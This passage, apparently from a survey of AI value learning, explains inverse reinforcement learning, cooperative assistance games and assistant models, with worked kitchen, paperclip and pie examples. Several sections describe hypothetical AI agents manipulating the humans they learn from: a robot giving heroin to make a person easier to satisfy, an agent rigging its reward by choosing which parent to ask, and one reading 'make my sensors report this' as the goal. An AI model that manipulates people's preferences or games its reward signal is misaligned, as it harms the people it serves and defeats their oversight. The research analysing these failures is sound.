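Petersen proposes to narrow down the goal with several signals. A frog that snaps at small dark moving spots might be after flies or just spots. If it also needs warmth, smell and sound before it snaps, "flies" becomes the better description. He would similarly give a machine many simple goals in the hope that only the intended, complex one satisfies them all. This should make crude deception harder, since one photograph of a happy woman would no longer be enough. But every signal still reaches the robot through its sensors,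 so "make all my sensors report this" remains a possible reading of the goal. Petersen thinks evolution shaped human goals in roughly this way, though he admits it did so imperfectly.

Even a robot that can identify the woman may have trouble working out what she cares about. *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, meaning things they believe exist but do not observe directly. She may want coffee from a farm that treats its workers well. Neither she nor the robot has seen the farm, and the robot can see only the label on the tin. If it fetches a tin with the right label from a farm that treats its workers badly, she will be pleased even though she did not get what she wanted.

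Demski and Garrabrant's last worry is that a machine could influence what people want. A machine that correctly treats human preferences as the source of value might still give people a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug, because they would then be very easy to satisfy.

### The 2016 exchange about steering the human

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already studied machines that interfere with their own learning. His paper *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an agent that gives equal weight to two utility functions, the number of cakes it bakes and the number of deaths it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which function is right, and it knows they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. It chooses not to ask, because the weights then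 stay equal and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The weights here are faulty, because an agent that knows what the answer will be should already believe it. Armstrong therefore required that no action change the weight the agent expects to give each utility function later. He called this "conservation of expected ethics", because ordinary Bayesian beliefs obey the same rule.

In September 2016, Stuart Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that both IRL and its new two-player version would lead to manipulation. If the robot can predict and influence what the human does, and assumes she is perfectly rational, it can push her into confirming, by word or deed, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

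Jessica Taylor and Christiano disagreed in the comments. Taylor gave an example in which a robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Whether or not the robot gives her a dose, she will then say whether she likes heroin, and the robot assumes her answer is right 80% of the time.

Giving the dose is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and withholding it is worth 0. The robot would learn as much either way, so it withholds the dose. It also doesn't expect a dose to change her mind. It puts the chance of her saying "I like it" at 44% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). That answer would raise its belief to 73%, while "I don't like it" would lower it to 14%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average 40%, the robot's starting belief.

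A real person who has had heroin may well ask for more, and Taylor's robot fails to predict this. Christiano argued that this mistake doesn't lead to manipulation, because a robot that takes her words at face value must be unaware that it influenced them, and so has no reason to try to influence them. If it is aware of its influence, it discounts her words. He wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

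Taylor did construct a machine that would behave as Armstrong feared, but it needs two models of the woman, one to predict what she will say and another to infer her values from what she says. Suppose the first model predicts that anyone who has had heroin will claim to like it, while the second still treats the claim as 80% reliable. The robot then expects to end up 73% sure that she likes heroin, so it values the dose at about 2.3 and gives it to her. Taylor called this design inconsistent with the IRL literature and knew of nobody who had recommended it. Christiano also found it odd, because the usual approach has one model, in which her values are a hidden cause of what she says.

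Armstrong replied that he had meant something else. Suppose a robot assumes that people always act rationally, and it sees that a person who was forced to take heroin then wants more. A reward function on which people like heroin if somebody forces it on them fits this behavior perfectly. Under the same assumption, the robot would conclude that a person who reports being happy while someone holds a gun to their head enjoys being threatened. A robot with this reward function does not need to change anybody's values, because it believes people already have the values it inferred.

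This danger is real but different from steering. The robot follows the evidence honestly but reaches an absurd conclusion because its model of the human doesn't account for addiction or fear. The evidence for that conclusion is also weaker than Armstrong suggests. Her craving shows only that she prefers more heroin to none once she has had some, not that she prefers this to never having had any. If she resisted the first dose, a model that treats her as rational should count that as strong evidence against the second preference.

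Taylor and Christiano's argument therefore holds only if her reward is fixed before the robot acts and the robot uses the same model to predict her words and to interpret them. Armstrong's argument requires a robot that uses two models which disagree, or a single model bad enough to mistake the effects of force for preferences. The two sides were closer than they sounded on whether anybody can build a good enough model, since Christiano said he was sceptical himself.

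### Why a passive observer is hard to corrupt

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later made this condition precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover the reward but not change it. Christiano had this kind of learner in mind. They call a process "unriggable" if no action changes the reward function the agent expects to end up with.

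An agent can still gain by manipulating a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the switch doesn't count as rigging. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the switch.

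Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where each step costs 0.1. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 by its own estimate, which still gave each career equal weight. By the correct reward it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

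They also return to the example of the envelope. An agent that has to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that reward. If somebody will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can write it first. The agent is harmless again if it has to maximise the reward somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, because forging the message would not help it learn what the original would have been.

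Like the agent with the hour-old envelope, a robot that learns from recordings before it starts work cannot influence the evidence. This is a better argument for passive observation than convenience, because the pitfalls that Armstrong and colleagues describe arise when an agent learns its reward while already pursuing it. They add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Christiano's delivery robot accepts corrections without this problem, but only if its model of the user is right from the start. A robot that only observes avoids this problem even if its model is wrong, but it gets no correction when it makes a mistake.

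### A reward that does not stay fixed

Even a recently learned objective can go out of date, because the human's preferences can change. The 2016 definition of the assistance game treats θ, the parameters of the human's reward, as static, and IRL usually does too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in present-day assistants, which infer a user's current preferences and then aim at those.

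Some changes in preference cause few problems. If the woman gives up coffee because she has learned that it keeps her awake, the robot can aim at what she would want if she knew the facts, which has not changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this as a partial solution, but points out that it does not cover people whose informed preferences change too, as hers would if she simply came to prefer tea.

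The problem is even harder when the robot causes her preferences to change. Suppose it makes her coffee a little stronger every week, and after a year she wants three cups a day and is delighted with the service. The robot has done very well by her current tastes, but by the tastes she had when it arrived, it has given her an expensive habit. A robot that assumes a fixed θ cannot distinguish the old tastes from the new ones, because it treats the third cup as evidence of what she wanted all along. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this is the normal case, since people form their preferences partly through the interactions that are supposed to reveal them.

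Taylor and Christiano's reply to Armstrong requires a reward that the robot's actions cannot affect, so it does not apply here. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that requirement and models changes in the person's reward, including those the AI causes. It compares eight definitions of serving a person whose reward can change. Each either risks encouraging influence that the person would not want or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

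## The view that human and robot are players in one cooperative game

A robot that learns only from recordings cannot tamper with its evidence, but it is limited to the evidence people happened to leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the second flaw in relying on IRL, less obvious than the coffee objection and harder to fix. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. The woman in the kitchen never opens the cupboard where she keeps the spare beans, and she switches the hotplate off in time, so a robot watching her learns nothing about what to do when the coffee tin is empty or the pot has boiled dry.

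People who want to pass on a skill teach it interactively. In the paper's example, the person explains the steps, shows the robot the backup supplies and tells it what to do if the pot has stood on the heating plate too long. The robot asks what the button with the puffy steam symbol does, then practises making coffee with the person's guidance, even if the first attempts are undrinkable. Standard IRL allows none of this. The learner takes no actions, so it cannot ask or practise, and the demonstrator chooses each action only for its effect on the coffee, so she has no reason to show the robot the supplies.

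Under IRL, she also can't tell the robot where the beans are. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that a person can use language to show an IRL system how she would like it to talk, but not to describe her goals. "The beans are in the top cupboard" is useful evidence only if the speaker chose the words for their effect on a listener, and IRL assumes that she acts as if nobody were listening.

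### The game, element by element

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors made the robot a player in a game with the human, instead of an observer of the human. They named the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Hadfield-Menell describes it as the simplest base case of an assistance game, with one person, one robot and a fixed reward.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates the game with a woman and a robot preparing a meal together. She wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In every round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits. They earn 1 point if they complete the meal she wants and 0 otherwise. She cannot tell the robot which meal she wants,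 which represents the difficulty people have putting their wishes into words.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen | Who knows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | States of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready | Both |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions of the human and the robot | Prepare one unit, or wait | Both, and each sees what the other does |
| T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) | Probability of the next state, given both actions | The amounts go up accordingly | Both |
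| Θ | Possible reward parameters | Sandwich or soup | Both know the possibilities, but only the human knows the true θ |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The shared reward | 1 point for the right meal | Both know the formula |
| P₀(s, θ) | Probabilities at the start | Nothing ready, both meals equally likely | Both |
| γ | Discount factor | Later meals count for less | Both |

The game starts with a random draw of the first state and of θ from P₀. The human sees θ. In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Each player's policy can depend on everything that player has seen so far.

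In this definition, both players receive the reward, but the robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the reward. If the robot could observe its reward, it could infer θ from that without relying on the human's actions. Because both players know P₀, the human can work out what the robot believes at any moment, provided she knows how it interprets her actions.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. If she wants soup, she earns reward only if the robot's later actions suit soup, so she cares how her actions change the robot's belief as well as how they change the ingredients. The robot gains from anything that tells it which meal to make. The reward therefore doesn't need separate terms for teaching or learning. In research on optimal teaching, by contrast, the objective is efficient learning, and a teacher with that objective would keep giving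 lessons after the robot knew enough to cook. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had a helper that did not know the person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, which left out her incentive to teach.

The game also differs from the principal-agent problem in economics, such as that between an employer and an employee. An employee has wishes of his own, so the employer has to design incentives that align his interests with hers. The robot's only objective is to maximise the human's reward, so any misalignment comes from what it does not know about θ. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors say that if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it in. This assumes that engineers can give a machine the objective of maximising a particular person's reward, which is the difficulty Demski and Garrabrant raised.

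### Why the robot's belief is enough

An optimal policy pair for the game is the human policy and robot policy that together earn the most expected reward. Finding such a pair looks hard because the game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a problem in which several agents share a reward but each sees things the others don't. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. They are hard partly because each agent has to form beliefs about what the others believe.

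A CIRL game avoids most of this because its only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that any CIRL game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. If the kitchen holds up to two units of each of three ingredients, it has 27 states, so with two possible meals the POMDP has 54 hidden states.

The proof borrows a technique from work on decentralised control. It introduces a coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. In every round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator then observes her action and updates its belief about θ. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by simulating them, and the two players can reproduce any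 coordinator by each simulating it, so the best coordinator and the best pair of policies earn the same reward.

An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief. Similarly, the cooperative game always has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the present state and its belief about θ. If two different histories leave the same food on the counter and the same belief in the robot, the robot can do the same thing after both. It doesn't need to model what the woman thinks it believes, because she knows everything it knows.

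In the optimal pair of policies, the human's policy depends on the robot's belief as well as the state and θ, so she must also keep track of a probability distribution inside the robot. The mathematics does not account for the effort this takes.

The reduction makes the problem easier, but POMDPs remain hard to solve in general, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) acknowledges. The reduction also increases the number of choices, because the coordinator chooses among decision rules for the human instead of single actions. With four possible actions and two possible meals, the human could follow any of 4² = 16 rules, and combining these with the robot's four actions gives 64 choices in every round. With six meals there would be 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384. In general the number is |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|, so every extra possible meal multiplies it by the number of actions available to the human.

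### Cutting down the human's decision rules

Malik and colleagues found that a planner can ignore almost all of these rules without losing the best one. Standard algorithms plan backwards from the last round. When such an algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, it has already settled what the robot will do after each possible human action and what that is worth for each θ. A woman who knows θ would look at these values and take the best action. The planner can do the same on her behalf:

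α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ).

Here σ is a plan for the robot, with an action aᴿ to take now and a follow-up plan σ(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ the human might take. The number α_σ(s, θ) is the value of that plan in state s to a human with parameter θ, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum replaces the search over decision rules, so the planner only has to choose among the robot's |Aᴿ| actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting robot policy is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each planning step fall by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

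The shortcut works only because the human knows everything. If she were unsure whether any bread was left, her best action would depend on her belief about it, and the planner would have to track that belief too.

In a version of the kitchen with two ingredients and two meals, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one 0.07. With three meals, they took 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds, a speed-up of about 3,500 times. With four or more meals, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the problem with six meals in 0.31 seconds. When a third ingredient was added, the standard method exceeded a two-hour limit, while the new one finished in five seconds.

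The same change allows the human to make mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum over her actions, the planner can average over them with Boltzmann weights. The only requirement is that her choices depend on values that include the effect of the robot's response. The noisy demonstrator in Bayesian IRL also makes mistakes, but she would act the same way if the robot weren't there.

These are still small games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work had explored games with around ten or fewer reward parameters, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that planning over beliefs in this way remains too slow for a robot to do while working. The speed-up also mattered to the argument because it let researchers study what optimal pairs do in games too big to solve by hand.

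In the three-ingredient kitchen, the robot begins by preparing meat, which both meals need. A human who ignores the robot picks at random among the ingredients useful to her. If she wants a sandwich and prepares bread, the robot still can't tell which meal she wants, since soup needs bread too. When such a human was paired with a robot that ran IRL on her behaviour, they failed to make the right meal up to half of the time.

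The optimal pair made the right meal every time. The human starts with tomatoes, which no sandwich contains, if she wants soup, and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it does no harm because two cooks can prepare four units of food in two rounds and a sandwich takes only three. The robot knows that she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich. Cognitive scientists call her behaviour pedagogic and the robot's interpretation of it pragmatic. The comparison shows how much the pair can gain when the human plays her half of the optimal pair, but both humans in it were simulated, so it is not evidence of how people behave.

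### Paperclips, staples and the price of a hint

IRL assumes that the demonstrator behaves like the first human in that comparison, who ignores the robot. To examine this assumption on its own, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship learning as a CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase the human and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone.

The deployment phase is easier to analyse. As noted in the case for passive observation, a robot that will get no more evidence about θ should act on the average θ (Theorem 2). The expected reward of any plan is a weighted average over θ, and the weights won't change without new evidence. The robot can therefore average the reward functions first and then make one plan for the result. If the reward is linear in θ, this is the same as averaging θ. The rule can fail during the learning phase, because a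 plan may be worth following for the information it would give the robot about θ.

IRL now reappears inside the game: running it and then acting on the average is the robot's best response to expert demonstration, written πᴱ. IRL is thus half of a policy pair, and it is the right half if she really does demonstrate as an expert. Theorem 3 concerns the other half. It states that in some games, a human who faces this robot does better by abandoning expert demonstration. In symbols, with br(π) for the best response to π,

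br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The proof again uses paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start.

An expert makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half, takes the average of one quarter, and makes 90 staples. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is one half and makes 50 of each. So on the first turn she is choosing between 92 staples, 92 paperclips, and 51 of each in total, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 92θ and 51 to her.

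Suppose that θ = 0.49. She likes staples a tiny bit better, and the expert choice is to make two of them.

| Her choice | Worth of her items | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples (expert) | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each (instructive) | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 points on her own turn by making one of each, and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The hint is worth giving as long as 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), which means θ must be above 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554, so she should make one of each when θ is between these two values.

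The robot's best response to this new policy is the same as before, because the average θ in the middle band is still one half, and her making two staples still means θ is low enough to justify making 90 more. Each player is now responding as well as possible to the other. The robot doesn't have to expect a hint. If it assumes she is acting as an expert, it will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly one half, but it will still make the batch she wants.

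The paper does not give the pair's average gain, but we can calculate it from the payoffs. Under expert demonstration, the average total over all values of θ is 69. The hint's benefit rises linearly from 0 at θ = 41/92 to 5 points at θ = 1/2, then falls linearly to 0 at θ = 51/92, so it averages 2.5 points within this band. The band covers 10/92, or about 11%, of the possible values, so the overall gain is 0.27 points and the new average is 69.27. If the robot had known θ all along, the average would have been 69.28.

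Theorem 3 proves that a gain exists. In the game used to prove it, the gain is about 0.4%, which is about 98% of the gain available. The robot already learns nearly everything it can use from expert demonstration, and one hint gives it almost all of the rest. The remaining 2% is lost mostly because the human has to make an item she likes slightly less to give a hint.

The human can hint by making one of each because an expert demonstrator almost never chooses that option out of the three available. It also corresponds to something useful that the robot can do. If the robot could make only 90 of one kind, it would only need to know which side of one half θ is on. It could learn that from the expert's choice, so the human would have no reason to teach. Teaching is therefore worth more when the robot has a greater need for information that ordinary competent behaviour doesn't reveal. In the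 kitchen, teaching was worth up to half of the meals, and the 2016 paper also found a large gain in its grid-world simulations.

### Two players with no agreed code

An optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before she sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this and add that computing such a pair is not the same as solving the game. In the proof of Theorem 1, a coordinator instructs both players. The researchers call it clearly infeasible to program a person this way, but suggest that the computed policies might help to train people as teachers. They left the case of several equally good pairs to later work.

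The kitchen game has several equally good solutions. In the one that Malik and colleagues describe, a woman who wants a sandwich waits. In another, from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, she prepares bread. As long as soup always begins with tomatoes, either action shows the robot that she wants a sandwich, and the meal is ready in two rounds. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) describes the general difficulty that agents can easily work out which joint actions are best without knowing which one to adopt.

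Misunderstandings can have worse results than the brief confusion in the bread example. The dissertation describes a game in which a robot learns in an area with grass, dirt and a target, and later works in an area that also has lava. The human either likes lava or dislikes it just as strongly, and her preferences are otherwise the same in both cases. The robot considers the two cases equally likely. Several routes to the target are equally good, and nothing she can do in the learning area involves lava.

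If the human picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess later. Neither player can improve on this alone. She has no reason to choose carefully if the robot ignores her route, and the robot is right to ignore a route chosen at random. Hadfield-Menell uses this to prove that two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair would.

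The human and the robot would do better with a code. For example, the left-hand route could mean "I like lava" and the right-hand one "I don't". She loses no reward by sending the message, and the robot then makes the right choice every time. But the reverse code works just as well. If she uses one code and the robot assumes the other, the robot will go into the lava exactly when she hates it, which is worse than if it had never tried to interpret her route.

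A later chapter of the dissertation shows the same danger in games where the human's actions affect nothing except what the robot knows. A good code lets the pair learn as fast as possible in these games, but a mismatched one can make them perform arbitrarily badly. Codes are most fragile here because the signals only communicate. In the kitchen, her signals also help make the meal. Tomatoes are a natural way to ask for soup because they go into it, so a robot that doesn't know the code would probably still guess right. The paperclip hint has the same advantage.

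People often coordinate without agreeing on a convention beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* points out that when several conventions would work, people tend to settle on the one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. For example, two strangers who have to meet at an unspecified time will probably both choose noon.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this idea into a procedure. A woman and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block, and then the robot places one. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in A. Someone building A alone would have to start at the side, while someone building B alone would be equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the woman places her block at the side, a robot that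 runs IRL raises its belief in A to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain of B. She therefore cannot get shape A whatever she does, even if the robot assumes she is a more perfect expert. The same happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third.

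Suppose we add one round of best responses. A woman who wants B, and who knows how this robot reasons and that it sometimes makes mistakes, will put her block on top, because that removes all doubt and has no downside for her. A robot that expects this will be certain that she wants A if she puts the block at the side. She can then get whichever shape she wants, whatever the robot believed at the start.

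The players can work this out separately because both start from the same picture of a person building alone, which acts as their focal point. The expert demonstrator of IRL is a poor description of a teacher but a useful starting point for teacher and learner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round leads to an optimal pair whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal lowers the reward. The paperclip game falls outside this class because the hint at θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 points, although one round happens to be enough there too. They leave open whether one round is enough in games where one action has to serve several goals.

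Players who meet often could also find a convention by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts on it. The assistant sees her action, responds, and then sees the reward, unlike the robot in the 2016 game. This feedback lets the assistant learn what her actions mean.

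Ananthakrishnan and colleagues separate the problem of computing a good pair of policies from the problem of agreeing on one. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs, too many to check one by one. In their method, the human plans for both players but seldom changes her plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions, tries out responses and shifts quickly to those that have brought high rewards. They prove that the two players end up with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

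No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists expect. This is true even if a single planner controls both players, so the missing 37% comes from limited computation rather than a failure to agree. Agreement does make the average shortfall shrink faster. If the players settle on a code beforehand, so that she can spell out a new plan as a string of actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 per round, compared with 0.1 without a code. Whether players without one can match this is an open question.

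Both guarantees depend on the human recomputing a joint plan from the history of her own preferences and sticking to it while the assistant is still learning. But a designer can choose only the robot's policy. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the human's policy is "not arbitrary or controllable", because biology, training and upbringing limit what people do.

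## The view that a helper must interact but need not treat the human as a strategist

If a designer can choose only the robot's policy, solving for the human's may be of little use. In a middle view, between passive observation and the full game, the designer takes people's behaviour as given and looks for the robot policy that helps them most. The robot still learns while helping and can ask questions, but the designer doesn't assume that the human keeps track of what the robot believes or plans her hints accordingly.

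### A helper that cannot see the goal

This approach is older than the 2016 game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant can see the person's actions and everything else except her goal. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The two then take turns, and either may pass. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view.

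The definition has most of the elements of the 2016 game, including two sets of actions and a reward that depends on something only the person knows. It also includes the person's policy, π, which the 2016 game leaves to be solved for. This policy gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal, and Fern and colleagues note that it need not be optimal in any sense. Since a real assistant won't know π for a new user, they start the assistant with a prior that favours nearly optimal policies, which it updates as it observes her actions.

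Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that modelling the human as a fixed policy π leaves out her incentive to teach, and the paperclip game illustrates this. If π has a person with θ = 0.49 make two staples, the assistant computes its best response to that, and nothing in the problem leads it to discover that both would gain if she made one paperclip and one staple. But π can be any policy, including one in which she makes one of each. A human with a fixed policy can therefore teach, provided that somebody has already observed or written down how she does it, although she won't adapt her teaching to a new robot.

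The assistant's problem can be hard even when the human's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. Ordinary POMDPs with deterministic outcomes are easier (NP-complete), but here the person's choices can still be random. In the proof, the person and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the person sets hers by tossing a coin. The hidden goal is one clause of the formula, and the assistant earns a point if that clause comes out true, but it cannot learn which clause it is from her coin tosses.

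People looking for a folder don't behave like that, so Fern and colleagues also study a more favourable case. For each action the person might take, the assistant has a matching helper action. If the assistant picks a helper action that suits her goal, she accepts the help and earns a bonus point. Otherwise she carries on as she would have and loses nothing. This assumes she is competent on her own, recognises useful help and can ignore the rest.

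In this setting, a short-sighted assistant does almost as well as possible. It offers whatever help looks best for the next step, and it learns from the human's refusals without planning to gather information. Its expected regret, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most ten bonuses on average, however long the task.

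Fern and colleagues tested their framework with people in two game-like environments, and in a tool that predicts which folder a computer user is heading for and offers shortcuts. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in all three. The researchers acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled the same tasks, so the tests mainly show that the general method is practical.

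### What fixing the human does to the game

Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Dragan, Abbeel and Russell from the 2016 paper, argued for such helpers in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah, then a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. He credited Fern's group and the 2016 paper with the models, and said that he and his co-authors wanted to explain what was good about them.

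With the human's policy πᴴ fixed, an assistance game becomes a single-agent POMDP. The reward parameter θ becomes a part of the state that the robot cannot see, and the human's behaviour becomes part of the transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′).

The sum runs over the human's possible actions aᴴ. When the robot sees her action, it multiplies its belief in each θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and rescales. The laundry robot made the same Bayesian update when the household used the rack, but this robot makes it while also acting itself.

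The robot now chooses only among its own actions, the same reduction in choices that Malik and colleagues achieved in the full game. But its policy is a best response to one particular human, and may not be part of any optimal pair of human and robot policies.

As Shah pointed out, an exact solution would still require the robot to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have and update them all as it watches her. In his paper, he set this difficulty aside and asked whether an optimal assistant would behave as we want.

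### Learning first, or learning while helping

Shah compared assistance with what he calls reward learning, in which one module estimates what the human wants and a separate module acts on that estimate. He counts IRL as an example. A reward learner can be as uncertain as an assistant, since its estimate may be a full probability distribution, and a cautious designer can have it maximise worst-case reward instead of average reward. But once it starts to act, it cannot plan to learn more.

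In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot should make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and add it.

Suppose Alice will be home in an hour, the crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another hour. The right pie is worth 9 points and a wrong one 0, and each hour she waits after getting home subtracts 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to the three fillings.

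| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Hours Alice waits | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a filling and start now | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing until Alice is home, ask, then make the pie | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A reward learner can follow either of the first two plans, but not the best one, because in that plan the robot asks its question after it has started work.

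People often suggested to Shah that the two modules could take turns, with perhaps ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting. He and his co-authors concluded that this doesn't work because the modules still don't coordinate. In the pie example, if the acting module's turn comes while Alice is out, it plans as if its current estimate were final. It therefore chooses an apple pie and may well start peeling the apples.

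Reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action, much like the two-phase game in the 2016 paper.

An assistant also has a reason not to ask some questions. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks Alice when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer tells the robot something about θ, so a module that only estimates θ has no reason to stop asking. An assistant considers what it could do with the answer. Suppose each question uses up 0.1 points of Alice's patience. Knowing her dinner time might be worth 1 point this evening. Knowing her hiding place might be worth 1,000 points in an invasion, but if the chance of one is a billion to one, the answer is worth only a millionth of a point. The robot can also wait to ask that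 question until an invasion happens.

The robot also doesn't always have to ask. In another of Shah's examples, it starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is a safe guess in most kitchens. When it notices Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. An IRL system could also learn that she wants a pie by watching her bake, but it would not help until the next time she made one.

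In these examples, Alice only has to answer the robot's questions and otherwise do what she was going to do anyway. The robot gains a good deal from interacting with her even though she makes no effort to teach it.

### A human who reacts but does not teach

Alice's behaviour will still change if the robot changes her surroundings. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a robot that uses this. In their example, a human walks through a maze to a target that the robot doesn't know, and the robot can unlock doors for her. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and plans her best route given the doors that will be open. She may make mistakes, following the Boltzmann rule from Bayesian IRL, but she never chooses a route to inform the robot.

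The robot in effect chooses the maze by choosing which doors to open. The human's first steps reveal very little if the only open path leads past every likely target, but her first turn reveals a lot if the paths to different targets divide at the first junction. Each maze gives the robot another set of inequalities like those of Ng and Russell, all of which the true reward must satisfy. The laundry robot had to wait for a damp week, but this robot can create informative conditions itself.

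Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that some environments are ideal for learning a reward. In experiments with mazes and randomly generated MDPs, their robot estimated the reward much more accurately than it could have with standard IRL. The method depends on the robot being able to greatly change what the human can do. A robot that could only hold a door open for a moment would learn little more than a passive observer.

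### Building houses in Minecraft

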